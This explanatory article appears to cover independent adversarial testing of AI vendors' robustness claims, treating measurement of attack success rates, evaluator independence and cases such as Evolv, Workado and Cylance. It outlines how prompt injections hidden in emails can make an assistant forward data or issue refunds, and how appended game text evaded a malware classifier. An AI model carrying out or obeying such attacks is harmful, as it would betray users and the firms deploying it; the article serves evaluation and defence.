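# Independent adversarial testing of AI developers' robustness claims

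## Robustness claims and adversarial testing: the basic terms

A robustness claim is a statement that an AI system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or conditions change, especially when someone is trying to make it misbehave. Buyers usually see such a claim as a single figure. Suppose a vendor offers a small mail-order firm a customer-service assistant that reads emails, looks up orders and drafts replies. The vendor claims on its sales sheet that the assistant "blocks 99% of prompt injections", meaning instructions hidden in the material it reads. The firm's staff, none of whom work on AI security, can't tell what the vendor counted as a prompt injection, how many it tried, what it counted as a block, whether it tested the version now on sale, or whether the figure is true. Finding out whether it is true requires adversarial testing, also called red teaming, in which people or software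 deliberately attack the system to learn how easily it fails.

### Accidents and attackers

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. Many of those changes are accidental. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) lists sensor noise, image compression, lighting and weather; the mail-order assistant would meet typing errors, half-finished sentences and receipts photographed at an angle. Researchers call the ability to cope with accidental changes non-adversarial robustness, or natural robustness, which is the term used in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand deliberate attempts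 to cause wrong or unwanted behaviour.

A vendor can honestly call a product robust after testing it only against accidental errors, but as Owotogbe and colleagues point out, robustness under one type of change does not establish robustness under every other. Customers make typing errors at roughly the same rate from month to month, so a large sample of last month's mail gives a fair picture of next month's. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and keeps trying until one works, so results on that sample do not establish that the product will withstand an attack.

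### Four kinds of attack

The oldest kind of attack is a small alteration to an image or file that makes a classifier (software that sorts inputs into categories) choose the wrong category. For example, someone might change a photograph of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier would label it a toaster. Specialists call the altered input an adversarial example. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mention more serious cases, including stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit signs.

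In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who finds an input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. If the vendor restricted the assistant to questions about orders, a customer who gets it to write his daughter's school essay has jailbroken it. The damage is a few pence of computing, but the same weakness matters much more when the developer had a serious reason for the refusal.

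In prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the user is usually the victim. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, so it can treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. For example, a stranger might email a firm and hide in the message a request that any summary end by recommending a certain brand of tea. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations with worse results, including false summaries of sources and an email assistant that forwards private messages to the attacker.

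People use the term "prompt injection" differently, and the difference matters to the mail-order firm. Vassilev and colleagues call the hidden kind "indirect prompt injection" and use "prompt injection" for a wider group that includes text users type themselves. A vendor who follows the wider usage could reach 99% on a test of mostly typed attempts with few or no planted emails, even though planted emails are the main concern for a product that processes strangers' mail all day.

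The fourth kind is an attack on an agent, which is software that prompts a model repeatedly, carries out the steps the model chooses (a web search, a database query, an outgoing message) and feeds the results back in. The attacks are largely the same as before, but they now lead to actions. Instead of putting an odd line about tea in a reply, an attack can add a meeting to the firm's calendar that nobody asked for or, if the assistant can issue refunds, send out money the firm doesn't owe. The mail-order product becomes an agent once the firm lets it send refunds without a person approving them. If the vendor measured its 99% on draft replies, that figure then describes a different system from the one the firm is using.

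### Who makes the claim and who checks it

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI model or product and makes claims about it. A developer that sells to a buyer is also the vendor. The mail-order assistant probably has two developers, one that trained the language model and one that built the product around it, and each may publish figures that do not cover the other's part. The firm is the buyer, and also the deployer, because it uses the system with its own customers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that firms in this position need tests in their own setting but rarely have the information from developers that they need to conduct them.

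An independent evaluator is a person or organization that tests the system, is not under the developer's control, and whose pay does not depend on the result. University groups, non-profits, consultancies and governments can all do this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption.

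Regulators decide what a developer has to show and who may show it, and they mostly accept the developer's own assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party (a few allow either). Some American states have gone further. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that requires yearly independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers and for catastrophic risks. They also describe a Californian scheme of September 2026 that officially designates evaluators but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Neither would require independent testing of a mail-order firm's assistant.

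*FLARE-AI* (2026), a work on reporting flaws in AI systems, classifies testing by the tester's distance from the developer. The developer's own staff do first-party testing, contractors it hires do second-party testing, and outsiders with neither tie do third-party testing. Some people use "third-party" more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies it to anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include employees of the same company who work on other teams.

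In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter standard. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to sustain this work over time. Taking part in a testing exercise is not enough to meet this standard. In a 2025 international exercise on testing agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models, so it is unclear whether it could have repeated the work alone.

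Even when a contractor is skilled and honest, a buyer needs to know whether the developer could have changed the scope of a second-party test or stopped publication of the result. The same question applies to the "embedded" evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit to their laboratories with employee-like privileges. These evaluators may see far more than any outsider, but Kalkar and colleagues already report tension over what they will be free to publish.

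### Testing a system, auditing a company

The term "red team" comes from the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s for the side that modelled the Soviet Union, and computer security later adopted it. Adversarial attacks on machine learning date from at least 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could get past filters by adding innocent words to their emails. Ten years later, others fooled neural networks that classify images. A US executive order on AI then brought red teaming into public policy, mentioning it eight times. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises described as red teaming and surveyed the related research. They found no consensus on scope, structure or what counts as success.

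An audit is broader than red teaming, which is a way of testing a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Test results are one kind of evidence an auditor may use, alongside logs, documentation and monitoring data. The auditor then has to judge whether the evidence as a whole is enough to support the claim.

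For the mail-order firm, a test would mean sending the assistant several hundred emails with planted instructions and counting how often it obeys one. Free software such as garak and PyRIT can automate part of this work. An auditor would instead ask the vendor who wrote the attacks behind the 99% figure, whether anyone dropped unfavorable results, and what happens when the underlying model changes. A vendor with immaculate records can still sell a weak product, and a product can do well in a test even though its maker has no plan for retesting it. People who treat red teaming as an audit may also share less about their weak points, a further reason to keep testing and auditing separate that Feffer and colleagues take from earlier work on security.

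### What goes into an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacks judged to have succeeded under stated conditions, so the vendor's claim to block 99% of attacks means a rate of 1%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that researchers use the term differently across studies and even within a single study. Some give each attack one try, while others allow many and keep the best result.

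The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. A crude judge might count any reply containing an apology as a blocked attack, even if the assistant apologises and then does what the attacker asked. Chouldechova and colleagues call judges "often highly imperfect" stand-ins for the criterion people care about.

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and can access, and how much effort they can put in. Access may be black-box, meaning the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, or white-box, meaning they can also see the AI model's internals. For example, one threat model might describe a bored customer with ten minutes, and another a fraudster who profits from every refund and can work on the attack for a month.

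The harness is the software around a model during a test: its prompts, tools and memory, the number of retries and the scoring. A guardrail is a filter or monitor that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. If a vendor runs the test with every guardrail switched on and then sells a cheaper version with fewer guardrails, it has tested a different system from the one it sells.

With these four settled, "blocks 99%" begins to be a claim that somebody could check, though stating it precisely takes more work than this.

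### Why a good average is little comfort

Suppose the firm tries the assistant for a month on 10,000 real emails and finds fault with ten of its replies. That is a respectable result for ordinary mail, but if none of the 10,000 senders was attacking, the firm has learned almost nothing about how the assistant handles attacks. Vassilev and colleagues treat accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. They note that the two can conflict, and that systems that developers optimise for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack.

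An average over attacks is better evidence, but it doesn't show how much the attacks differ. Suppose the vendor tried 100 different attacks many times each and found an attack success rate of 1%. Every attack might work once in a hundred tries, in which case an attacker who sends 100 emails has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once, if the tries are independent. Or one attack might work every time and the other ninety-nine never, in which case anyone who finds that attack gets through whenever they like. In general, if attack *i* works with probability *pᵢ*, the vendor reports the mean of the *pᵢ*, while the attacker looks for the largest.

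Real measurements show the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts against a model at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The average success rate for a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while individual prompts' chances of success became far more varied, a change that the average alone would not reveal.

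There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a perfect score. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The proof doesn't estimate how hard that prompt is to find, and in practice increasing that difficulty is most of what a defender can do. Testing lets developers close off routes that attackers would otherwise use, and can make a successful attack take more effort than a given attacker will put in. A fraudster seeking one refund will give up long before a criminal group that can reuse the same trick on every firm that bought the assistant.

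## Why a developer's own test results need an outside check

The vendor behind the mail-order firm's assistant chose what to test, which attacks to use, how to score the replies and which results to publish. Each of those choices can change the 99% figure even if the product stays the same.

Suppose the vendor tests the assistant with 1,000 planted emails. It takes 900 from an old public list, and the assistant resists them all, perhaps because the model's developer trained it on that list. The vendor's staff write the other 100, and 30 of those succeed, so the assistant has blocked 97% overall. If the vendor then counts any reply containing a warning as a block, only 10 successes remain and the rate rises to 99%. The vendor can publish that figure without lying, even though a fraudster who writes his own emails may still succeed about three times in ten.

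The developer also has a reason to choose the testing option that gives a better result each time, since a higher score sells more subscriptions. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because staff usually look harder for faults in a test when the result is disappointing than when it is pleasing.

The buyer sees only the final score. If one vendor tests its product harshly and reports a robustness score of 85%, and another tests a weaker product gently and reports 99%, the buyer will probably choose the weaker product. The first vendor then has a reason to soften its test. It will get credit for testing harshly only if an outside tester runs the same attacks on both products.

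The risk of lost customers and lawsuits only partly deters developers from exaggerating their test results, though it matters more to a large developer with a name to protect. The penalty comes after the sale and depends on the buyer noticing the failure. If a planted email makes the assistant forward a customer's address to a stranger, the buyer may never find out. If it makes the assistant send a refund, the loss may look like ordinary fraud.

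Publishing more detail would help only up to a point. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many security details confidential, and that interpreting the rest often takes an expert. Public information today rarely shows the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

### Three products that did worse than advertised

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised an accuracy of 98.3% and from 2023 charged $49 a month for unlimited use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, looked into where the number came from. According to the FTC's August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built the tool's model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use.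 They had built it using research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

Workado took its 98.3% from the students' published results on academic text, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain writing. On a mixture of human and AI writing from outside academia, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces. Workado ran no tests of its own on that kind of text.

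The FTC was a little imprecise in its press release when it gave the 53% as the tool's accuracy, compared it to a coin toss and credited "independent testing". The 53% is the accuracy on AI-written text alone, and the overall accuracy of 74.5% is poor but well above a coin toss. The testers were independent of Workado, but they had built the model themselves. The outside check consisted largely of reading results that Workado could also have read.

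It also checked only accuracy, and nobody tried to fool the detector. An adversarial test would have been easy to think of, since Workado advertised the same product as able to "transform AI text into undetectable AI content". Workado settled, so the claims in the complaint remain allegations. The FTC's final order bars the company from making claims about its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025).

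Evolv's case is worse because the company could point to an outside test. It sells AI scanners that check for weapons on people entering stadiums, hospitals and schools. Its chief executive claimed in 2021 that the scanners could recognise "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". That year the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner at a stadium in Ohio. NCS4 later published a score of 2.84 out of 3, which Evolv presented as validation by a "fully independent third party".

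NCS4 had also written a longer private report. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* revealed that the scanner had scored only 1.3 out of 3 for large knives in that report, missing them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, or ten times. Sources differ on the detection rate for knives of all sizes. NBC Chicago gives 58%, which matches the 42% miss rate for large knives, while the research firm IPVM gives 53%.

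IPVM obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents, and its *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes how the same test produced 2.84 using a scoring sheet that Evolv itself had drafted. The sheet gave far more weight to things like working lights and a connection icon than to finding weapons. Evolv had also paid for the test (about $20,000, by the estimate of two people IPVM spoke to), and its staff marked up changes in at least 14 drafts of the report. Their deletions included the finding that "knives were not consistently detected".

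NCS4 answered that Evolv had only offered comments, that the evaluators approved every change to their own remarks, and that nobody at NCS4 had edited a rating. It added that its reports record observations and do not validate a product. Evolv argued that publishing the scanner's weak points would give attackers a blueprint, and said that customers could read the private report under a confidentiality agreement. The security concern has some merit, since a list of the knives that the scanner misses would help someone carry one through. But Evolv could have kept the list private without presenting the 2.84 score as independent validation.

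In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of deceptive advertising. One example was a seven-inch knife that reportedly passed a school's scanner in October 2022 and that someone then used to stab a student. When officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises a second charge as Evolv's failure to disclose that it had helped design the NCS4 test and remove negative information. Evolv settled, agreeing to let certain schools cancel their contracts and to stop misrepresenting its tests and their results. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* describes a similar dispute in Britain over the word "validated". The firm that ran the UK tests said that judging the results was outside its remit.

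The NCS4 exercise falls between an accuracy check and an adversarial test. The evaluators carried weapons through the scanner, but they followed criteria the seller had written, which a real attacker would not do. A trial in ordinary use can establish even less about detection. The digital rights group EFF reports that a trial in New York's subway produced 118 false alarms and detected twelve knives in 2,749 scans. The false alarm rate was about 4%, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many weapons went through unnoticed.

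In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber set out to defeat Cylance's antivirus software, which used a machine-learning model to judge whether a file was malicious. They studied how the model scored files and found that it was strongly biased towards a particular video game. When they added harmless text from the game to malicious files, the model failed to flag the top ten malicious programs on a monthly list and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance disputed that this was a universal bypass and changed the product.

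An accuracy test of any size would have missed this weakness, because ordinary malware doesn't have parts of a video game attached to it. Researchers have since broken many published defences for language models in a similar way, by designing attacks for the specific defence.

Even when outsiders test one of the largest AI models, the public may not get a figure to compare with the developer's. MINT Lab's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. Both sides first approved the code. The encrypted prompts and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) then went into a sealed-off part of Google's computers, so AVERI could not see the weights either. Only AVERI graded the answers, so Google controlled neither the attacks nor the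 scoring. But AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score, so a firm that buys a product built on Gemini knows that a check took place but not the result.

### Three jobs for an outside tester

Developers themselves see a role for outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes its practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which gives such assessment three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

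Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor can rerun the developer's tests, review their design, or check the whole argument from results to conclusion. Assessors usually rerun tests whose results are surprising or close to a safety threshold. Reruns can expose coding errors, biased scoring, or a model that behaves differently when the wording changes slightly. The assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum concedes are often hard to get.

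Rerunning a test repeats any flaw in its design. Anyone who had repeated the NCS4 exercise with Evolv's scoring sheet would probably have gotten about 2.84 again. A review of the design would have found the lights and the icon, and would have exposed the problem with Workado's 98.3% without new tests. But a reviewer who only reads the design can't catch mistakes the developer's staff made while running the test.

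The Forum calls a conclusion about safety robust if it holds up when somebody tests it by different methods. (A robustness claim, by contrast, is about the system.) The assessor picks the methods, and adversarial testing is one of them. Skylight Cyber tested Cylance this way, though nobody at Cylance had asked it to. For the mail-order assistant, a tester would write new planted emails instead of resending the vendor's 1,000.

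Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, such as biologists who can judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon. This can greatly improve a developer's tests, but as the Forum acknowledges, it is less about evaluating claims. If a vendor mentions that outside experts "took part in testing", a buyer should ask what they did, because experts who wrote some of the questions may not have checked the result the vendor advertises.

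In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. This is unsurprising in a document about the Forum members' own practice, but it means that a developer making a claim also decides how much outside checking the claim gets.

### What developers do better

Developers can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that they know their systems best. Their staff can read the training records and inspect the model's internals. They can also attack unfinished versions, switch off the guardrails one at a time to see which matter, and continue testing for months. An outsider who has only a login and two weeks will often find less.

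Outside evaluators sometimes get less than two weeks to test a model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release but got four. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work. It also disclosed the shortfall under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators under which at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

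When a test that short finds little wrong, a reader can't tell whether the model was sound or the test was too brief to find its flaws. A hurried outside test could even leave buyers worse off than no test, if the developer cites it as reassurance. The Forum says outside assessments complement internal ones and do not replace them, which seems right judging by SecureBio's four-day test.

Knowing the system better makes a developer good at finding faults, but a buyer also needs to know whether the developer reported the faults it found. Developers also create much of the gap in access themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

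Developers can also test one another, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models. A rival has the skill, the computers and some motive to look hard for flaws. But it also knows that its own models will be tested in return, and both firms benefit if the public trusts AI in general. Such an exchange is a better check than either firm's own claims, and it would be stronger if somebody with no model to sell had a say in what the firms published. It doesn't help the vendor of a mail-order assistant, whose rivals are unlikely to test it for free.

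### What makes a tester independent

In September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on what independence should mean for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings.

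A tester whose fee doesn't depend on the result still has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be hired again. NCS4 worked for a fixed price, and as far as the documents show, its fee did not depend on Evolv's score. But during the work it was also seeking more money from Evolv, including sponsorship of conference luncheons at $10,000 each. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for further safeguards, including compulsory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also calls for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and audit firms, and urges work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

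Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, announced on the day the letter appeared, is worth comparing with these conditions. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training and talk to staff. This access largely addresses the complaint that outsiders see too little. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years.

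Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, though it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. NPR reports that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies, and that the two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict. If that business is significant, the arrangement fails the letter's condition on commercial ties. Accenture's evaluators may still do honest and thorough work, but readers will have to wonder whether the business relationship influenced a favourable report, a doubt they wouldn't have about an unfavourable one.

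METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has gone further than most in describing its own conflicts. It takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. Even so, according to NPR, it disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its use of companies' products without paying for all the computing, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see the next model could lose that access by annoying the developer, even if the developer pays it nothing. This pressure is hard to avoid without some legal right of access, but disclosure at least lets readers take it into account.

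Personal ties are harder to measure. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is small, and people who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them or know someone who does. Evaluators that excluded everyone with such a tie would lose much of their expertise, so waiting periods and disclosure look more practical than a ban.

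Control over publication can matter more than any of this, and it depends on the contract's wording. OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If NCS4 had worked under such terms, it could have told readers of the public report that some of the results on knives were missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

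Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal attestation before it can publish anything that rests on conversations with employees, unless it can establish the finding on its own. Its work therefore relies heavily on employees speaking candidly, which they may be reluctant to do. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees shortly before it signed the contract, citing its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and no public evidence settles the matter. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could have every form of access in the contract and still learn less than they need.

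## Turning a claim into a testable statement

Suppose the mail-order firm hires a tester, who plants instructions in 100 emails and gets the assistant to obey five of them. Since the vendor claimed to block 99%, the tester reports that the claim is false. The vendor replies that two of the five weren't prompt injections, that the firm had a filter switched off, and that no real fraudster would spend a week attacking a mail-order company. Nothing on the sales sheet rules these replies out. To avoid the argument, the tester has to write down what the 99% means before sending the first email, and preferably get the vendor to agree to it.

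Owotogbe and colleagues argue that a claim has to be this specific before anyone can weigh evidence for it. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a stated accuracy when someone adds a stated amount of random noise to the test pictures. The stated accuracy is the acceptance criterion, the level the result has to reach. A claim about attackers needs more parts because attackers, unlike random noise, have a goal and a budget.

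### The six parts

The tester should specify six things, in this order: the exact system and its settings, the attacker, what counts as success, the denominator, the number of tries, and the rate. The order matters because earlier choices limit later ones. For example, the tester can't list the harmful acts that count as success before knowing which tools the assistant has.

Fixing the system means recording the product's version, the underlying model, its tools, its filters and every setting. Anthropic's system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that it publishes with each model, show how much these details matter. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan, succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5 on coding tasks. In September it reported 2.68% for the same model and tasks. The increase probably came from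 a filter that, by September, was sending suspected hacking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which was easier to attack. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that got a valid response in the Opus 5 test. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, which passed no requests to another model, stayed at about 0.3%.

Even specialists get settings wrong. Gray Swan discovered that in some runs it had labelled "without thinking", the model had written out its reasoning before answering, because Anthropic had changed the default. Results also depend on the task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack an earlier model, Opus 4.6, failed in one coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

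The tester needs to describe the attacker in a written threat model that states the budget as an amount of time or money. In September Gray Swan also ran a newer version of Shade, which it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 coding scenarios, with the same 200 attempts at each, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the older version to 90.93% with the newer one. Anthropic cautions that the newer version had practised on the test scenarios, which real attackers can rarely do. That is a good reason not to treat 91% as a forecast, but it is no reason to prefer the lower figure, because the older version had practised on them too.

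The tester should define a successful attack as an event that can be checked in a log. For the mail-order assistant, that might be issuing a refund the firm doesn't owe, or sending a customer's address to a stranger. The tester also has to decide beforehand how to count partial successes, such as a refund that the assistant prepares but leaves for a person to approve. Whoever judges the results will still make some mistakes.

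The denominator is the total that a rate is a share of. Shade's 0.56% success rate in July was a share of all attempts. It broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third, because it had 200 attempts at each and needed only one to work. Anthropic published both figures, but a sales sheet usually gives only one. Chouldechova and colleagues think the term "attack success rate" is misleading, since studies usually count the share of goals attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked.

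A large collection of attacks may also contain very few techniques. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a small model on each collection, then attacked both models in new ways. At worst, the new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the model trained on the smaller one in 11. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few techniques. This was a small test, though the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. A vendor that claims to block thousands of attacks should be able to say how many techniques they represent.

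That leaves the number of tries an attacker gets at each goal, and the rate the vendor claims after that many.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues formalize most of this. They define a threat model for jailbreaking with three components. The success criteria, *s*, determine which replies to a harmful request count as failures of the system. The goal distribution, *D*, describes which harmful requests attackers make and how often. The conditions, *C*, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. These components and a rule for combining repeated tries define α, the probability that an attack on a given system succeeds. An attack success rate is only an estimate of α, from a test that uses a judge in place of *s* and a finite list of requests in place of *D*.

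For the mail-order firm, *D* is the hard part to specify because nobody knows what share of its attackers will want refunds, customers' addresses or free advertising for tea. The tester can only choose a mix and write it down, which makes the claim testable even if the mix turns out to be unrealistic.

Comparing two rates requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail this condition, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix it. Measurement validity means that each test measures the probability it is supposed to measure.

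One of their examples of an unfair comparison comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who tested two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The Huang group's own method scored 89% and an older one scored 31%. For the older method, the group used 500 steps to refine text added to each harmful request, then took a single reply from the model. For their own, they took eight replies at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and had software pick the most promising one to judge. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The new method may still be better, but these two scores can't establish that.

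Chouldechova and colleagues then tested a version of Llama 2 without using a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 plain requests from another study 50 times, at a high temperature, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that other study had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repeated attempts can account for much of what looks like the success of a clever attack.

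Those 160 requests also show how validity can fail. All were supposed to break AI providers' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy in one case, borderline in seven and clearly fine in two. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about safety, however many tries the tester allows.

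### One try and many

If each email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, a fraudster who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of at least one success. For *k* emails the chance is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 10% after ten and 50% after 69. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. If the vendor's 99% holds only for single emails, the product is far weaker than one that still stops 99% of attackers after 100 tries each. Assuming independent tries, the stronger product could fail on only about one email in 10,000.

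People can easily leave out the number of attacks when they repeat a figure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same 2.3% as an attack success rate but doesn't mention the 15 attacks. A reader who took 2.3% as the rate for a single attack would calculate about 29% for 15.

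That calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no result affects the next, which is rarely true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

One likely reason is that some targets are much weaker than others. In July Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on 14 tasks in which it operated a computer, with 200 attack attempts on each. The overall success rate of 0.54% works out to 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all on one task. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about nine of the 14 tasks would have had at least one. If task *i* has its own success rate *pᵢ*, the expected share of tasks with at least one success in *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ.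 This average is never higher than the formula's result for the average rate, because the curve flattens as *pᵢ* rises.

Tries can also affect one another. A hundred rewordings of a trick the assistant already recognises are worth little more than one try, and a vendor that blocks a sender after three odd emails cuts the attack short. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Making the full number of tries and counting the results is safer than trying once and calculating the rest.

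### Capability, safeguards and comparison

The right test also depends on the kind of claim the developer makes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about capability, safeguard performance and comparison.

A capability claim is about what a model can do at all, so the tester should give the model the best tools, harness and budget that a capable user would have. A weak test makes a dangerous model look harmless. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says that in such cases the score describes performance at the tested budget, not the most the model can do.

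To test a claim about safeguards, the tester should use the strongest credible attack that the stated adversary has the resources to carry out. The Institute's experts found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI gave them, then built a custom harness to apply it throughout long tasks. A tester who only typed in prompts could have supported only a narrower claim about resistance to simple prompting. OpenAI warns that too large a budget can exaggerate the danger, and suggests reporting the cost of each success where testers can measure it. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, a fraudster would need to send 100 emails on average for each refund, which would cost very little.

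A comparison has to use the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness (or set of harnesses) for every system. This makes the ranking fairer, but it can understate how badly each system would do against an attack designed for it. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, though its advice on safeguards would make those tests harder for its models to pass.

"Blocks 99% of prompt injections" is a claim about safeguards. If the vendor's evidence is that its product ranked first of three tested on the same 1,000 old emails, that evidence only compares the products. The ranking could be right even if the 99% figure is badly wrong.

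### A system-card figure, part by part

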